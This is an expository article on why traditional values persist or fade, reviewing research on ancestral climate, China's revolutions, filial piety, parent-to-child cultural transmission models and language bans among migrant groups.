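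If the world keeps changing quickly, reliance on tradition should decline. Copying traditions becomes less useful than checking them, so traditionalists have fewer children or attract fewer imitators, and their share of the population falls. Rapid modernization would first leave many people with outdated values and only later weaken their respect for tradition in general. The formula for x* gives the end point of this process but not how long it takes.

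Some societies have changed much faster than the model would imply. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which both abandoned their traditional practices for European customs within a generation. Puritans who settled on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century gave up their traditional values and turned to privateering and large-scale slavery. If most people copied only their elders, such changes would take several generations. People must also have learned from their contemporaries, or most must have decided for themselves that the old ways were no longer worthwhile.

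### A test with past climates

Giuliano and Nunn tested the model using climate as their measure of past stability, because people could not have influenced it. Climatologists have reconstructed temperatures since the year 500 from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. Giuliano and Nunn divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy generations of twenty years and calculated how much the average temperature varied between generations in each part of the world. They then matched today's populations with the places where their ancestors had lived.

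Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how much they resemble someone who values tradition and follows the customs handed down by religion or family. Giuliano and Nunn compared the answers in 74 countries, controlling for current income, distance from the equator, and how complex settlements and political institutions had been before industrialization. Countries with ancestral climate instability one standard deviation higher scored 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, or 36% of a standard deviation in the national averages. In the same analysis, a country would have to be more than three times as rich as another to score 0.20 points lower.

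When Giuliano and Nunn compared ethnic groups within the same country, the effect was only 0.08 points, or about 5% of a standard deviation. In points, that is less than half the effect across countries, so unmeasured differences between countries may well account for part of the international result. Comparing the percentages would exaggerate the gap, because individuals differ much more than national averages do.

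They also tested whether old practices had lasted longer among people whose ancestors had lived in a stable climate. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a gap of 10 percentage points in women's employment in 1970 predicted a gap of 6.6 points in 2012. In the country with the least stable, a gap in 1970 predicted essentially no gap in 2012. Cousin marriage and polygamy followed the same pattern, as did some customs among the children of immigrants.

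Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada were also less likely to speak their traditional language if their ancestors' climate had been unstable. Giuliano and Nunn used detailed North American drought records to separate changes between generations from ordinary year-to-year variation, and the changes between generations still predicted lower use of traditional languages. This supports the model, in which people have reason to distrust their grandparents' advice after a lasting change in climate but not after a single bad year.

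All these tests concern practices rather than values. The question about tradition comes closer to a value, but it measures respect for custom in general. Ancestral climate did not predict the other cultural traits that Giuliano and Nunn examined, including Schwartz's. At most, then, a stable ancestral climate explains how firmly people keep their traditions, whatever those traditions are.

### Doubts about persistence studies

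Studies that link the distant past to the present share a statistical problem because neighbouring countries tend to have similar climates, religions, histories and values. A sample of 74 countries therefore provides far fewer than 74 independent pieces of evidence, and a significance test that ignores this can make a coincidence look like a strong effect.

The economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 such studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Kelly replaced their historical variables with random numbers that were similar in nearby places, and these often fitted the modern data better than the real variables had. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known results lost statistical significance.

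Selective reporting can make such results look even stronger. Researchers can test many combinations of past events and modern outcomes, and they are more likely to write up the ones that seem related.

Defenders of this research reply that better comparisons can rule out many accidents of geography. Giuliano and Nunn, for instance, compared people who lived in the same American city but had ancestors from different countries. This removes the influence of where people live now, but it does not fully solve the problem, because the ancestral countries also have neighbours with similar climates and customs. Kelly found that studies with more careful designs generally held up no better than simple ones.

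A replication has also challenged the comparisons within cities. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), whose paper shares the original's title, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, checked the original article's description of its methods against the computer code. They counted 26 mistakes in the analyses of individuals and could correct 14 of them with the published files. After those corrections, 9 of the 17 main estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

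One problem is that the 1930 US census apparently did not ask all Native Americans about their language. In the data, nobody in 68 of the 83 groups spoke an Indigenous language that year, and almost all recorded speakers were Navajo or Hopi.

Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, reply that their tables are correct and that the dispute is mostly about whom to include. They report that their conclusions hold without the 1930 census, but some estimates for Indigenous Americans weaken considerably when they exclude people outside metropolitan areas. They argue that this exclusion is a poor test because it removes most of the people they wanted to study. In one analysis, the sample falls from 35,403 to 9,569.

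Bertoli and colleagues argue that the code does not do what the article describes, and the reply does not fully answer this criticism. They take no position on which choices make more sense. They also did not re-examine the comparisons between countries, the results most exposed to Kelly's objection. It remains plausible that a stable past strengthens tradition, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

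### Families and revolution in China

China offers a different kind of evidence because its government tried to stop families from passing on their advantages and their culture. The Communist Revolution and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 aimed to remove cultural differences and inequalities of wealth and education. In *Persistence through Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues used archives, a census and household surveys and found that, in the short run, people did become more alike both economically and culturally.

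The differences later returned. Grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite earn 17% more than people from other families. They are also more individualistic, less opposed to inequality, more favourable to markets and education, and more likely to believe that hard work brings success. In a revised version, *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina and colleagues put the income gap at 16% and report that the grandchildren have completed over 11% more years of schooling. They conclude that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives also survived.

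The comparison is between families in one country, so similarities between neighbouring countries cannot explain the result. The result also complicates Inglehart and Baker's idea that schools and mass media maintain a national culture. The Chinese state controlled both and used them against the old elite's values, so families must have been able to preserve some differences without help from either.

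It is less clear that the grandchildren inherited these particular views. People who earn more and have studied longer may favour markets and tolerate inequality because the system has treated them well. Families that suffered as landlords may also have taught their children to distrust campaigns for equality, in which case the revolutions produced part of the difference.

Even if the values came from the grandparents, they suited the period after China began its market reforms in 1978, when ambition and respect for education helped people get ahead. A family that taught its sons never to leave the ancestral village would have found that lesson much harder to pass on.

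## The view that values in conflict with modern work go first

Some psychologists think people shed the values that get in the way of modern work and keep those that don't. Modern economies reward people who stay at school, work for wages and move to where the jobs are. A family that forbids its sons to leave the village gives up the wages they could earn in a city, while a family that only expects them home for the new year gives up very little. On this view, the ban on leaving should disappear sooner than the new year visit. *Understanding the Persistence of Traditional Values in Modern Society* (2025), which examines filial piety in China and Japan, calls this view the adaptation account.

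On this view, each value's survival depends on whether it conflicts with modern work. Ancestor worship could last indefinitely in a rich and secure country if the ceremonies do not clash with office hours, even as a father in the same household loses the right to choose his son's occupation. Migrants also have to choose whether to keep their customs when jobs in the new country pay better for people who adopt local ways.

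A rough calculation shows how large the cost has to be. Suppose people tend to copy whoever does well, and a value reduces its holders' success by a fraction c. In each generation, the odds that someone holds the value then fall by that fraction. If a share p₀ held it at the start, the share p after t generations satisfies

p / (1 − p) = (1 − c)ᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

If 90% of people hold the value at first and it reduces their success by 20%, 82% still hold it after three generations. If it halves their success, 53% do. As in Nunn's model, copying alone can be too slow to explain a collapse within a lifetime, even when the value severely reduces success. A value that doesn't affect their success stays at 90% in this calculation, though in real life fashion or propaganda could still remove it.

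### Yang's limited convergence

The Taiwanese psychologist Kuo-shu Yang began with a simpler idea, that people become less traditional to the same extent that they become more modern. In the 1970s he built a questionnaire that placed everyone on a single scale from traditional to modern. *Critique of the methodology of empirical research on individual modernity in Taiwan* (Hwang, 2003) quotes Yang's later admission that this stage of the research probably contained "several serious mistakes".

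Yang then measured traditional and modern attitudes on separate scales. The traditional scale covered submission to authority, filial piety and ancestor worship, conservatism, fatalism and male dominance. The modern scale covered egalitarianism, self-reliance, optimism, the pursuit of pleasure and equality of the sexes. *Yang's Cultural-Ecological Psychology* (McWhorter, 2025) reports that Yang found only one pair of direct opposites, male dominance and equality of the sexes, and that people could hold the other traditional and modern attitudes together.

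From this Yang predicted that modern societies would converge only in part. Industrial life would replace the traditional characteristics he called "specific-functional", those tied to a particular practical task, and leave the rest alone. His examples were farming and hunting skills. But these are skills rather than values, and it is much harder to tell whether humility is useful in a factory than whether hunting is.

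Yang also described how people cope when old and new values conflict. Some keep to tradition entirely, some reject it entirely, and others take one side but borrow a little from the other. People may also compartmentalize, like a man who believes in democracy in politics but rules his family as an autocrat. Others integrate the two sets of values into something more coherent. A few withdraw and fail to adapt.

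Integration often keeps a practice but changes its meaning. Yang gives the example of a widow who stays unmarried by choice, where custom would once have compelled her. Political loyalty can likewise survive without an emperor. Taiwanese people who score high on modernity still speak of *yuan*, the fate that brings people together, but connect it less with reincarnation. Such cases are difficult to count because a survey of behaviour would record the widow as traditional, while a survey of her reasons would record her as modern.

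### Western machines, native ethics

Official programmes in nineteenth-century China and Japan aimed for one of the responses Yang describes, learning modern technology but using it under traditional ethics. After defeats by European powers, Chinese officials such as Li Hongzhang began building arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s. Zhang Zhidong, a provincial governor, later popularized their formula as "Chinese learning for the substance, Western learning for practical use".

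Western technology was hard to adopt without Western values. Between 1872 and 1875 the Chinese government sent 120 boys to New England to study, and in 1881 it called them home, partly because officials feared that they were turning into Americans. The translator Yan Fu objected to the idea that China could take the technology alone, because he thought it depended on Western institutions and habits of thought. He argued that an ox is built to carry loads and a horse to gallop, and that nobody can give an ox the uses of a horse.

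Japan's defeat of China in 1895 discredited the Chinese programme. The government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell a few years later. Writers of the New Culture Movement then attacked the ethics the programme was meant to protect. Chen Duxiu blamed filial piety and hierarchy for China's stagnation, and Wu Yu wrote that teaching these values had made the country a factory for obedient people.

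Japanese reformers had a similar slogan, "Eastern ethics, Western techniques", but they were far more willing to change their institutions. After 1868 the new government abolished the samurai's privileges and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling. It then used the schools to teach loyalty and filial piety, which an imperial decree of 1890 made the basis of education. The Civil Code of 1898 gave the head of each household authority over whom its members married and where they lived.

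In Japan, fathers' power over their adult children helped to supply wage labour, although it seems an obvious example of a value that would obstruct it. Textile mills recruited many young women through contracts with their fathers. The household head kept his legal powers through half a century of industrial growth, until 1947, when he lost them under the Allied occupation that followed Japan's defeat in the war.

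### What parents want from children

The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı made the claim more precise by asking what family members need from one another. On a poor farm without pensions, children work from an early age and later support their parents. The parents therefore have good reason to want many children, prefer sons and demand obedience, because an independent son might leave them destitute. Kağıtçıbaşı calls this the family model of interdependence, in which family members depend on one another both materially and emotionally.

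Wages, savings and pensions make parents less dependent on their children for material support, and parents have fewer children. A child's independence no longer threatens the parents' livelihood, and it becomes useful at school and in skilled jobs. *Partner Choice Patterns Among the Descendants of Turkish Immigrants in Europe* describes urban parents who raise their children to be more autonomous so that the children can compete, and who let them choose whom to marry.

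Older theories of modernization predicted that such families would eventually adopt the Western model of independence, in which grown children lead separate lives. Kağıtçıbaşı argued that this last step was unnecessary. A daughter can have her own salary and opinions and still telephone her mother every day. *Context dependent cognitive development in Bhutanese children* summarizes the predicted result as high autonomy combined with high relatedness, which Kağıtçıbaşı calls psychological interdependence.

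The evidence comes from the Value of Children surveys, which asked parents why they wanted children. "Value" means the benefits parents see in having a child, so the answers reveal their moral views only indirectly. Hoffman's *Cross-National Value of Children Study* lists eight countries for the 1975 round: Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States. In a later round, researchers interviewed about 13,000 grandmothers, mothers and adolescents in 15 countries.

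Turkey took part in 1975 and again in 2003. In results Kağıtçıbaşı presented at a 1975 conference in İzmir, 71% preferred a boy and 23% a girl. People wanted sons for prestige and support in old age, and valued daughters for their manners and closeness to their mothers. Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca (2005), in *Value of Children and Family Change*, compared the two surveys and found that economic reasons for having children had declined sharply while psychological ones had grown just as sharply. By 2003, more parents preferred daughters than sons. Kağıtçıbaşı and Ataca note that the results agree with the model.

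The model can explain the reversal without any new belief about the sexes. Once parents want company from their children more than income, they give more weight to the closeness they always saw in daughters. Turks had not necessarily come to treat men and women as equals, and in some countries gender roles have lagged well behind very fast economic growth. The later Turkish sample also covered only one large city and two rural areas.

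Interviews suggest that parental control and material help go together. The women interviewed for *Low-Income Turkish Mothers' Conceptions and Experiences of Family Life* relied on grandmothers and other relatives for childcare and money, and in return mothers-in-law interfered in how they raised their children. The mothers also showed their children more open affection, with no apparent loss of closeness. A family that can pay for a nursery can refuse the interference, which is roughly what the theory predicts people will do as they grow richer.

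### The two halves of filial piety

Filial piety, the duty of children to their parents and the central virtue of Confucian ethics, divides in much the same way. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) distinguishes a reciprocal part from an authoritarian part. The reciprocal part is emotional and financial care for one's parents out of affection and gratitude. The authoritarian part is obeying them because of their rank, suppressing one's own wishes, and fulfilling the duty to continue the family line.

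In Confucius's time, filial piety was mainly reciprocal, based on affection and the return of kindness. From the Han dynasty onwards, rulers stressed submission because a father's authority over his children served as a model for the emperor's over his subjects. Bedford and Yeh expect affection to remain fairly stable as societies change, but they expect obedience to vary with social conditions.

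Early psychologists reported a decline in filial piety using questionnaires that mostly measured obedience. Studies from about the same time that asked about care and support found no decline. *Evolution of the Conceptualization of Filial Piety in the Global Context* (Bedford and Yeh, 2021) reports that in Taiwan, submission became less important and affectionate care became more important. *Changes of filial piety in Chinese societies* describes a similar pattern in Hong Kong and Beijing, where people still respect their parents highly but no longer have to follow their opinions. This distinction may also explain why so few East Asians name obedience as an important quality in children, despite their reputation for honouring parents.

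Hwang cites a review of family research in Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China that suggests why the two parts separated. Young people who finished higher education earned their own income in jobs outside the family, so their parents had less power over whom they married and how they spent their money. Most children were still willing to support ageing parents, and relatives still helped one another in trouble. The authoritarian part is also weaker among people with more education and higher status, as the theory would predict, although schooling may weaken it directly.

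National data are less clear. *The transition of eldercare responsibility and traditional filial piety concepts* uses the Chinese General Social Survey, in which people rated seven statements from 1 to 7. The average total rose from 37.46 in 2006 to 37.86 in 2017, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, people born more recently scored lower. But the total combines statements about a father's authority and the need for a male heir with statements about gratitude and support, so a fall in agreement with one group could cancel out a rise in the other.

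The same survey also asked who should bear the main responsibility for old people. More than half of respondents said old people's children. Younger generations gave this answer more often than people born in the 1940s, who were more likely to name the government or themselves. The young scored lower on traditional filial piety as a whole but accepted more of the duty of care. They may feel more grateful, or older people may not want to be a burden.

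Care may also have survived because parents still need it. Villagers were much less likely than city dwellers to have a pension, and had about twice the odds of saying that children should be responsible. The law also supports the duty. China's Marriage Law of 1980 gave parents who could not provide for themselves the right to demand payments from their children, and some local governments have required adult children to take their parents for a monthly haircut. Bedford and Yeh cite research finding that written support agreements between parents and children weakened affection and led to more lawsuits.

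Filial piety can gain support during rapid growth. A Hoover Institution essay on the Pacific Rim describes a repeated survey in which the share of people choosing it from a list of values rose from 61% in 1963 to 73% in 1983. People may have associated it with different duties by 1983. The South China Morning Post reported that in a Chinese newspaper's survey of 1,856 people, 91.5% called filial piety important and 60.9% wanted to add new ideas to it.

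### Moral decline or emancipation in China

Many Chinese people describe the changes since 1978 as a loss of morality altogether. In *The Moral Crisis in Post-Mao China*, the philosopher Ci describes a crisis that members of the society perceive by their own standards. So and Chu (2022) attribute the crisis to "state neoliberalism", the combination of market reform with Communist Party rule. In The New Republic's *How Bad Is China's Moral Crisis?*, the anthropologist Jing Xu says everyone in China talks about the crisis but nobody can prove it objectively.

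*Rethinking Modernization and Value Change in China* (2025) tested the idea with World Values Survey data from 2007, 2012 and 2018. People who grew up after the reforms reported higher moral standards and more diverse and emancipative values than earlier generations. Standards also rose over time across the whole population. The study concludes that Chinese morality has changed rather than declined.

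Wang, Xin and Hou (2024) reached a compatible result in *Cross-temporal meta-analyses of changes and macro causes in moral disengagement*, which combined earlier studies of students. Moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for wrongdoing, fell among secondary school pupils between 2010 and 2021 and among university students between 2008 and 2020. It fell as markets, cities and the number of laws in force grew. But many things in China rose steadily in those years, so the correlations are weak evidence about the cause.

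Both results fit the view that people keep values compatible with modern work. Someone who buys from and works for strangers has more use for general honesty than a villager who deals mostly with relatives. But both studies measure attitudes rather than conduct. The data also begin almost thirty years after the reforms, too late to detect a collapse in the 1980s or 1990s followed by a recovery. Greater diversity alone may feel like decline to people with strict standards whose neighbours no longer share them.

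### Judging usefulness in advance

The theory works only if researchers can tell which values conflict with modern life before they see which ones disappear, and their record at this is poor. Chen Duxiu's generation thought Confucian ethics held China back, but Hwang points out that many scholars later attributed the East Asian boom of the 1980s to the Confucian emphasis on study and hard work. In his questionnaire, Yang even counted the opinion that higher education is useless as a sign of traditional Chinese attitudes. He also listed weak ties with relatives among the traits useful in industrial society, yet mutual support in Chinese families has lasted.

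The same value can be useful and harmful at once. Health workers and other respondents in *The role of cultural values and norms in the adoption and implementation* said that filial piety both helped and hindered new services for old people in China. In the Chaoshan region, for example, some people see a parent's visit to a day care centre as proof that the children have neglected their duty.

Chinese views of sex show another limit of the theory. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports in *Study reveals evolving sexual attitudes in China* that between 2010 and 2021 people became more accepting of premarital sex and homosexuality but remained largely opposed to extramarital sex. The change in views of premarital sex fits the theory, because long schooling delays marriage and makes chastity before it harder. The growing acceptance of homosexuality is more difficult to explain, because most office workers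 lose nothing at work by condemning it.

Attitudes to authority are also hard for this view to explain. Gao, Wang and Tam (2024), in *Chinese social value change and its relevant factors*, found that these attitudes became more favourable in China between 1990 and 2012, although obedience to parents was declining in Chinese societies. Yang could answer that people had compartmentalized, and that deference to the state brought rewards that deference to a father no longer did. This is plausible, but he could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

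*Attitudes of Chinese College Students Toward Aging and Living Independently* describes a rival theory that doesn't depend on judging how useful a value is. It holds that when traditional ideas conflict with modern culture, the important ones persist and the unimportant ones give way. The persistence of filial piety as a whole seems to support this theory, at least in what people say openly, though research on implicit attitudes found a shift in the modern direction. But obedience, which was central to filial piety for two thousand years, is now the part in decline, so conflict with modern work seems a better guide here than importance.

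Kağıtçıbaşı's theory is the easiest to test because it links the change in values to parents' financial dependence on their children, which researchers can measure separately. China introduced a pension scheme for villagers in 2009, between the two surveys on filial piety. If the theory is right, support for obedience should have fallen most where parents came to depend least on their children's money, while affection held steady. If affection fell just as much, or obedience did not fall at all, that would be evidence against the theory.

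## The view that early learning and group identity protect values

According to the adaptation account, whether a value survives depends on how much it hinders people at school and at work. Other researchers think this matters less than how people learn the value and whether it marks them as members of a group. On this view, a rule with no practical use could last for centuries because parents teach it to small children, or because anyone who drops it seems to be deserting the group.

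### What children learn first

The American anthropologist Edward Bruner proposed the early-learning hypothesis in 1956, after fieldwork among the Mandan-Hidatsa, an Indigenous people of North Dakota. According to the hypothesis, when two cultures meet, people hold on longest to what they learned first, as small children within the family, and more readily give up what they learned later.

Bruner also asked why some Mandan-Hidatsa families had adopted white American ways when most of their neighbours had not. He studied 48 families in Lone Hill, a village so isolated that most residents had no close dealings with white people. According to Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1956*, a set of summaries of that year's articles, 14 of the families no longer regularly attended the traditional dances and ceremonies. All 14 had a white parent, grandparent or great-grandparent who had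 stayed and played an active part in family life. Only three of the other 34 families had such a relative. Another family's white ancestor had left without helping to raise the children, and that family had kept to the old ways.

One family is weak evidence, but it suggests that upbringing mattered more than descent. The results also show that early learning doesn't favour tradition as such, since a child with a white grandfather in the house learned American habits as early as the neighbours' children learned Mandan-Hidatsa ones. Bruner could not rule out that families already drawn to white ways were more likely to marry white people and keep them in the household.

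Some of the changes described so far fit this hypothesis poorly. Children everywhere learn to obey their parents before almost anything else, yet British support for teaching obedience fell sharply within a generation, and many older Europeans apparently changed their minds about homosexuality. Early learning may have slowed these changes, but it did not prevent them.

### What parents pass on

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, geneticists at Stanford, began to study cultural learning mathematically in the early 1970s. Public claims about the genetic basis of intelligence prompted the work, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024). Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman wanted to show how much of the resemblance between relatives could come from culture. They divided cultural transmission into vertical (from parents to children),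 horizontal (between peers) and oblique (from other adults, such as teachers).

Vertical transmission is the most conservative because each family reproduces its own ways, whereas one teacher or celebrity can influence thousands of children at once. Suppose that 90% of people hold a value, that children take their view of it from their parents with probability *v*, and that they otherwise take it from schools and media that reject the value. After *t* generations, the share of people who hold it is

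p = 0.9 × vᵗ.

If *v* is 0.9, 66% still hold the value after three generations. If *v* is 0.5, only 11% do.

In a study published in 1982, Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and their colleagues surveyed American students, their parents and their friends to find out which traits parents pass on. Students' answers correlated with their parents' at 0.57 on religion and 0.32 on politics. The correlations with friends ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* lists reading horoscopes and drinking coffee or tea among the traits that parents passed on more weakly. It also notes that the influences of mother and father added up, with no extra effect when the parents agreed.

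Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, updated the survey with 1,905 students at an Australian university and 4,000 of their relatives and friends. For 582 of the students, they had answers from at least one parent and at least one friend, so they could estimate the influence of parents and friends separately. The figures below show how many standard deviations a student's score rises when the parents' or the friends' score rises by one standard deviation and the other group's score stays the same.

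| Area of life | Parents | Friends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religiosity | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Environmentalism | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Health | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Social life | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Screen use | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reading | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Religion is the only area where parents clearly matter more than friends. In most other areas, parents and friends have similar influence, and parents are less likely to pass on a value when their children's friends don't share it. For example, 71% of students were above average in environmentalism when both their parents and their friends were, compared with 51% when only their parents were and 38% when neither group was.

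The resemblance in religion also lasts. In the 223 cases that included a grandparent, grandparents' religiosity correlated at 0.54 with that of the students' parents, most of whom were in their forties or fifties. The correlation between those parents and the students was not much higher, at 0.63. But families whose grandparents agree to fill in a questionnaire may be unusually close.

Some of the resemblance probably doesn't come from teaching, since parents and children share genes and students may choose friends who already agree with them. Since 1982 the correlation between students and their friends on religion has roughly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.41, while the correlation with parents has barely changed. Tamariz and colleagues suggest that friends may now communicate more, and that international students may have recruited friends from their own country who shared their religion.

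A correlation between parents and children on a trait is evidence that differences between families persist, but it doesn't show that the average level does. If every student were less religious than their parents by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect. Tamariz and colleagues found that students who were not religious, or who held left-wing views, had mostly been influenced by something other than their parents and friends. Religion can therefore be the trait that parents pass on best and still decline from one generation to the next.

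Parents have more control where children have few other teachers. In 1986, the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated that children among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the forests of the Central African Republic, learned most of their practical skills from their parents. Fogarty and colleagues report that later studies replicated and refined this result. Schools, television and the internet give children other people to learn from, so modernization tends to lower *v*.

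### Kinship and core traditions

If families pass on some customs more faithfully than others, those customs should still be shared by peoples who separated long ago. Rosalba Guglielmino, Cavalli-Sforza and their co-authors tested this in 1995 with an atlas of customs in African societies. They compared how closely each custom followed language, geographical distance and vegetation, and found that kinship and family customs mostly followed descent.

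*Semes and Genes in Africa* (Hewlett, de Silvestri and Guglielmino, 2002) added genetic data for 36 ethnic groups. When two groups live far apart but have similar genes or languages, a custom they share probably comes from common ancestors. When they live close together but are unrelated, one probably borrowed it from the other, or both took it from a neighbour. When they live far apart and are unrelated, they probably developed it separately.

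Of the 109 customs Hewlett and colleagues studied, 45 fitted one pattern clearly enough to classify. Ten of the 17 kinship, family and community customs in this group had apparently come from ancestors, and only two from neighbours. Of the eight house-building customs, one was inherited and five were borrowed. The researchers attribute the difference partly to early learning and partly to identity, since kinship customs can help people tell members of their group from outsiders.

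Their results don't all support this explanation. Chiefdoms and small states also followed descent, although people don't learn political organization in infancy. Expanding peoples may have imposed their political order on others. Taboos on sex after childbirth appear to have spread between neighbours, even though they concern intimate family life. Some of the evidence is also thin, since 35 of the 109 customs fitted no pattern and some of the classified ones occurred in only three societies. Most of the groups had no modern means of communication when ethnographers described them, so the study shows which customs lasted over centuries among farmers and herders, but not which survive once every home has a television.

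*Are Cultural Phylogenies Possible?* (1997), by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and his co-authors, took up the more general question of whether a culture has a family tree, as a species does. *On the shape and fabric of human history* (Gray, Bryant and Greenhill, 2010) summarizes the four possible answers. One is the core tradition hypothesis, which proposes that each culture has a core of tightly connected traits that people inherit from their ancestors and that outsiders rarely influence, surrounded by peripheral traits that people readily borrow.

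The main alternative to the idea of a cultural core is that the whole culture holds together and is passed down as a unit, with little borrowing of any kind. Other possibilities are that a culture consists of several separate packages, each of which can spread on its own, or of loose traits with no lasting connection. If there is a core, modernizing societies should adopt foreign machines, clothes and music long before they change their rules about family or religion. If cultures consist of packages, a society might replace all its marriage customs at once and keep its religion. Loose traits would disappear one at a time, in an order that depended on each one's merits and on chance.

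Language offers the clearest example of a core. People borrow words for new foods and tools much more often than they borrow basic vocabulary. But enough upheaval can break up a core. Enslaved Africans developed the language Sranan in Suriname, which the English founded as a slave colony in 1651 and where Dutch became the official language in 1667. Gray and colleagues analysed Sranan's basic vocabulary and found that it had strong links to both English and Dutch and did not fit on a single branch of the family tree.

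*Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture* (Holman, Wichmann and colleagues, 2015) tested how long inherited customs last, using 80 features of 1,271 societies. Among societies the same distance apart, those whose languages had a common ancestor within about the last 4,000 years were more alike. Societies whose languages were more remotely related were no more alike than those with unrelated languages, although the languages themselves still resembled each other. It therefore seems unlikely that cultures have a very ancient core. But the study averaged over all the features, so the result would hardly have changed if five of the 80 had lasted for 8,000 years.

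### How hard parents try

The surveys and the African studies don't explain why some parents work harder than others to pass on a value. In 2001, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published a model centred on parental effort. In the model, a minority makes up a share *q* of the population. Minority parents pass on their trait directly with probability d_min, and majority parents pass on theirs with probability d_maj. A child whose parents fail copies a random member of the population.

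The child of a minority family therefore ends up with the minority trait with probability d_min + (1 − d_min)q. A child from a majority family acquires it only if the parents fail and the child then happens to copy someone from the minority, which has probability (1 − d_maj)q. If both groups have equally large families, weighting these probabilities by the size of each group gives

change in q = q(1 − q)(d_min − d_maj).

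Suppose the minority is 10% of the population. If minority parents succeed in passing on their trait with probability 0.6 and majority parents with probability 0.2, the minority's share rises to 13.6% in the next generation. If the probability for minority parents is 0.1 instead, the share falls to 9.1%. The equation has no term for whether the trait is useful, true or suited to office work.

Parents have more reason to work at passing on their values when their group is small. A Catholic family can rely on its neighbours to do much of this in a Catholic town, but not in a Protestant one. If each group's effort rises in proportion to the share of people outside the group, the minority in the first example stops growing at 25%, because both groups are then trying equally hard. A small group can therefore keep its values indefinitely, even in a society where everyone watches the same television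 and goes to the same schools.

However, the model favors minorities more than it seems to, because it assumes that some majority children convert. In the first example, 6.4 of the 13.6 percentage points come from minority families and the other 7.2 from majority children who copied someone in the minority. That is plausible for a taste in food, but few Protestant children become Catholics just because they met one. If no majority children converted, the minority would shrink to 6.4%, even though its parents were three times as successful as everyone else's. To avoid this, minority parents would have to try even harder or have more children.

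Another assumption of the model is that parents want their children to be like them. Many migrants would rather their children succeeded in the new country, and they may make no effort to pass on some values. Their effort then depends on which values they see as essential to who they are.

### Values that mark the group

The sociologist Jerzy Smolicz thought that the values most likely to survive differed between ethnic groups in Australia. In *Community Languages, Core Values and Cultural Maintenance*, Smolicz and Secombe argue that people who reject the values that mark a group risk exclusion from it, and that these values become most visible when outsiders threaten the group.

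For some groups the core is language. Smolicz and Secombe name the Poles, the Greeks, the Baltic peoples and the French speakers of Quebec, who all had to defend their cultures against powerful neighbours. But the Irish kept a strong national identity after most of them had stopped speaking Irish, and many Jews speak no Jewish language in daily life. In other groups the core might be a religion or a form of family life. The value that one migrant community keeps longest could therefore be the first that another gives up.

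To identify these cores, Smolicz and Secombe asked young people which parts of their culture were vital to its survival in Australia. They surveyed 75 people at a Latvian summer school, 73 at a Polish leadership camp and 103 at a conference of Greek students, as well as trainee teachers from various backgrounds. Every group put speaking its language first. The share who called it vitally important ranged from 91% among the Latvians to 54% among trainee teachers from English-speaking families. Poles and Greeks put close family ties second, while Latvians chose reading and writing the language.

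These results support the importance of language but not the idea that groups have different cores. Even the trainees from English-speaking families chose language, though English was not under threat in Australia. The question may have prompted that answer, or language may be the first thing people think of when someone mentions a culture. The three ethnic samples also came from events held to promote the group's language and culture. Young Greeks who had drifted away from the community, for example, were unlikely to attend a conference of Greek students during their holidays.

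*Selective Multiculturalism* argues more broadly that the data were too weak to support the theory. Smolicz later named the Greeks, Poles, Latvians and Vietnamese as language-centred, but the main questionnaire, with 442 respondents, had covered only Greeks, Italians, Poles, Latvians and Croatians. Four of the ten studies behind a later version of the theory were apparently unpublished. The critique goes too far when it claims that Poles and Greeks put family above language, because they ranked family above reading and writing the language but below speaking it.

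The young people's behavior also differed from what they said was vital. Most spoke mainly their ethnic language with their parents and older relatives, but only between a quarter and a half of the Latvians and Poles, and far fewer of the Greeks, did so with friends from the same background. About two-thirds of the Greeks had attended Greek classes after school for at least four years because their parents insisted. Their parents evidently made the kind of effort that Bisin and Verdier describe, but passed on respect for the language more successfully than the habit of speaking it. A better test would follow many values through several generations of migrants, as Francesco Giavazzi and co-authors later did in the United States.

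### When a ban strengthens identity

Smolicz and Secombe's claim that threats make people defend their core values is easier to test, because governments have sometimes restricted a group's language suddenly and only in certain places. During and after the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools. In *Backlash* (2020), the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka compared German Americans who attended school under the bans with older German Americans and with those in states without a ban.

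Fouka concludes that the bans strengthened the German identity they were meant to weaken. As adults, the affected children were more likely to marry other German Americans and to give their own children distinctly German names. They were also less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War.

Because this study compares age groups and states, it is much stronger evidence than a survey at a summer camp. Its results fit Bisin and Verdier's model if parents made up for what the schools no longer taught. They fit the early-learning hypothesis less well, since the bans affected school-age children, who were past the years that Bruner thought most important. Resentment may also explain some of the results, because a boy whose teachers treated his family's language as a disgrace might choose not to volunteer without any influence from his parents.

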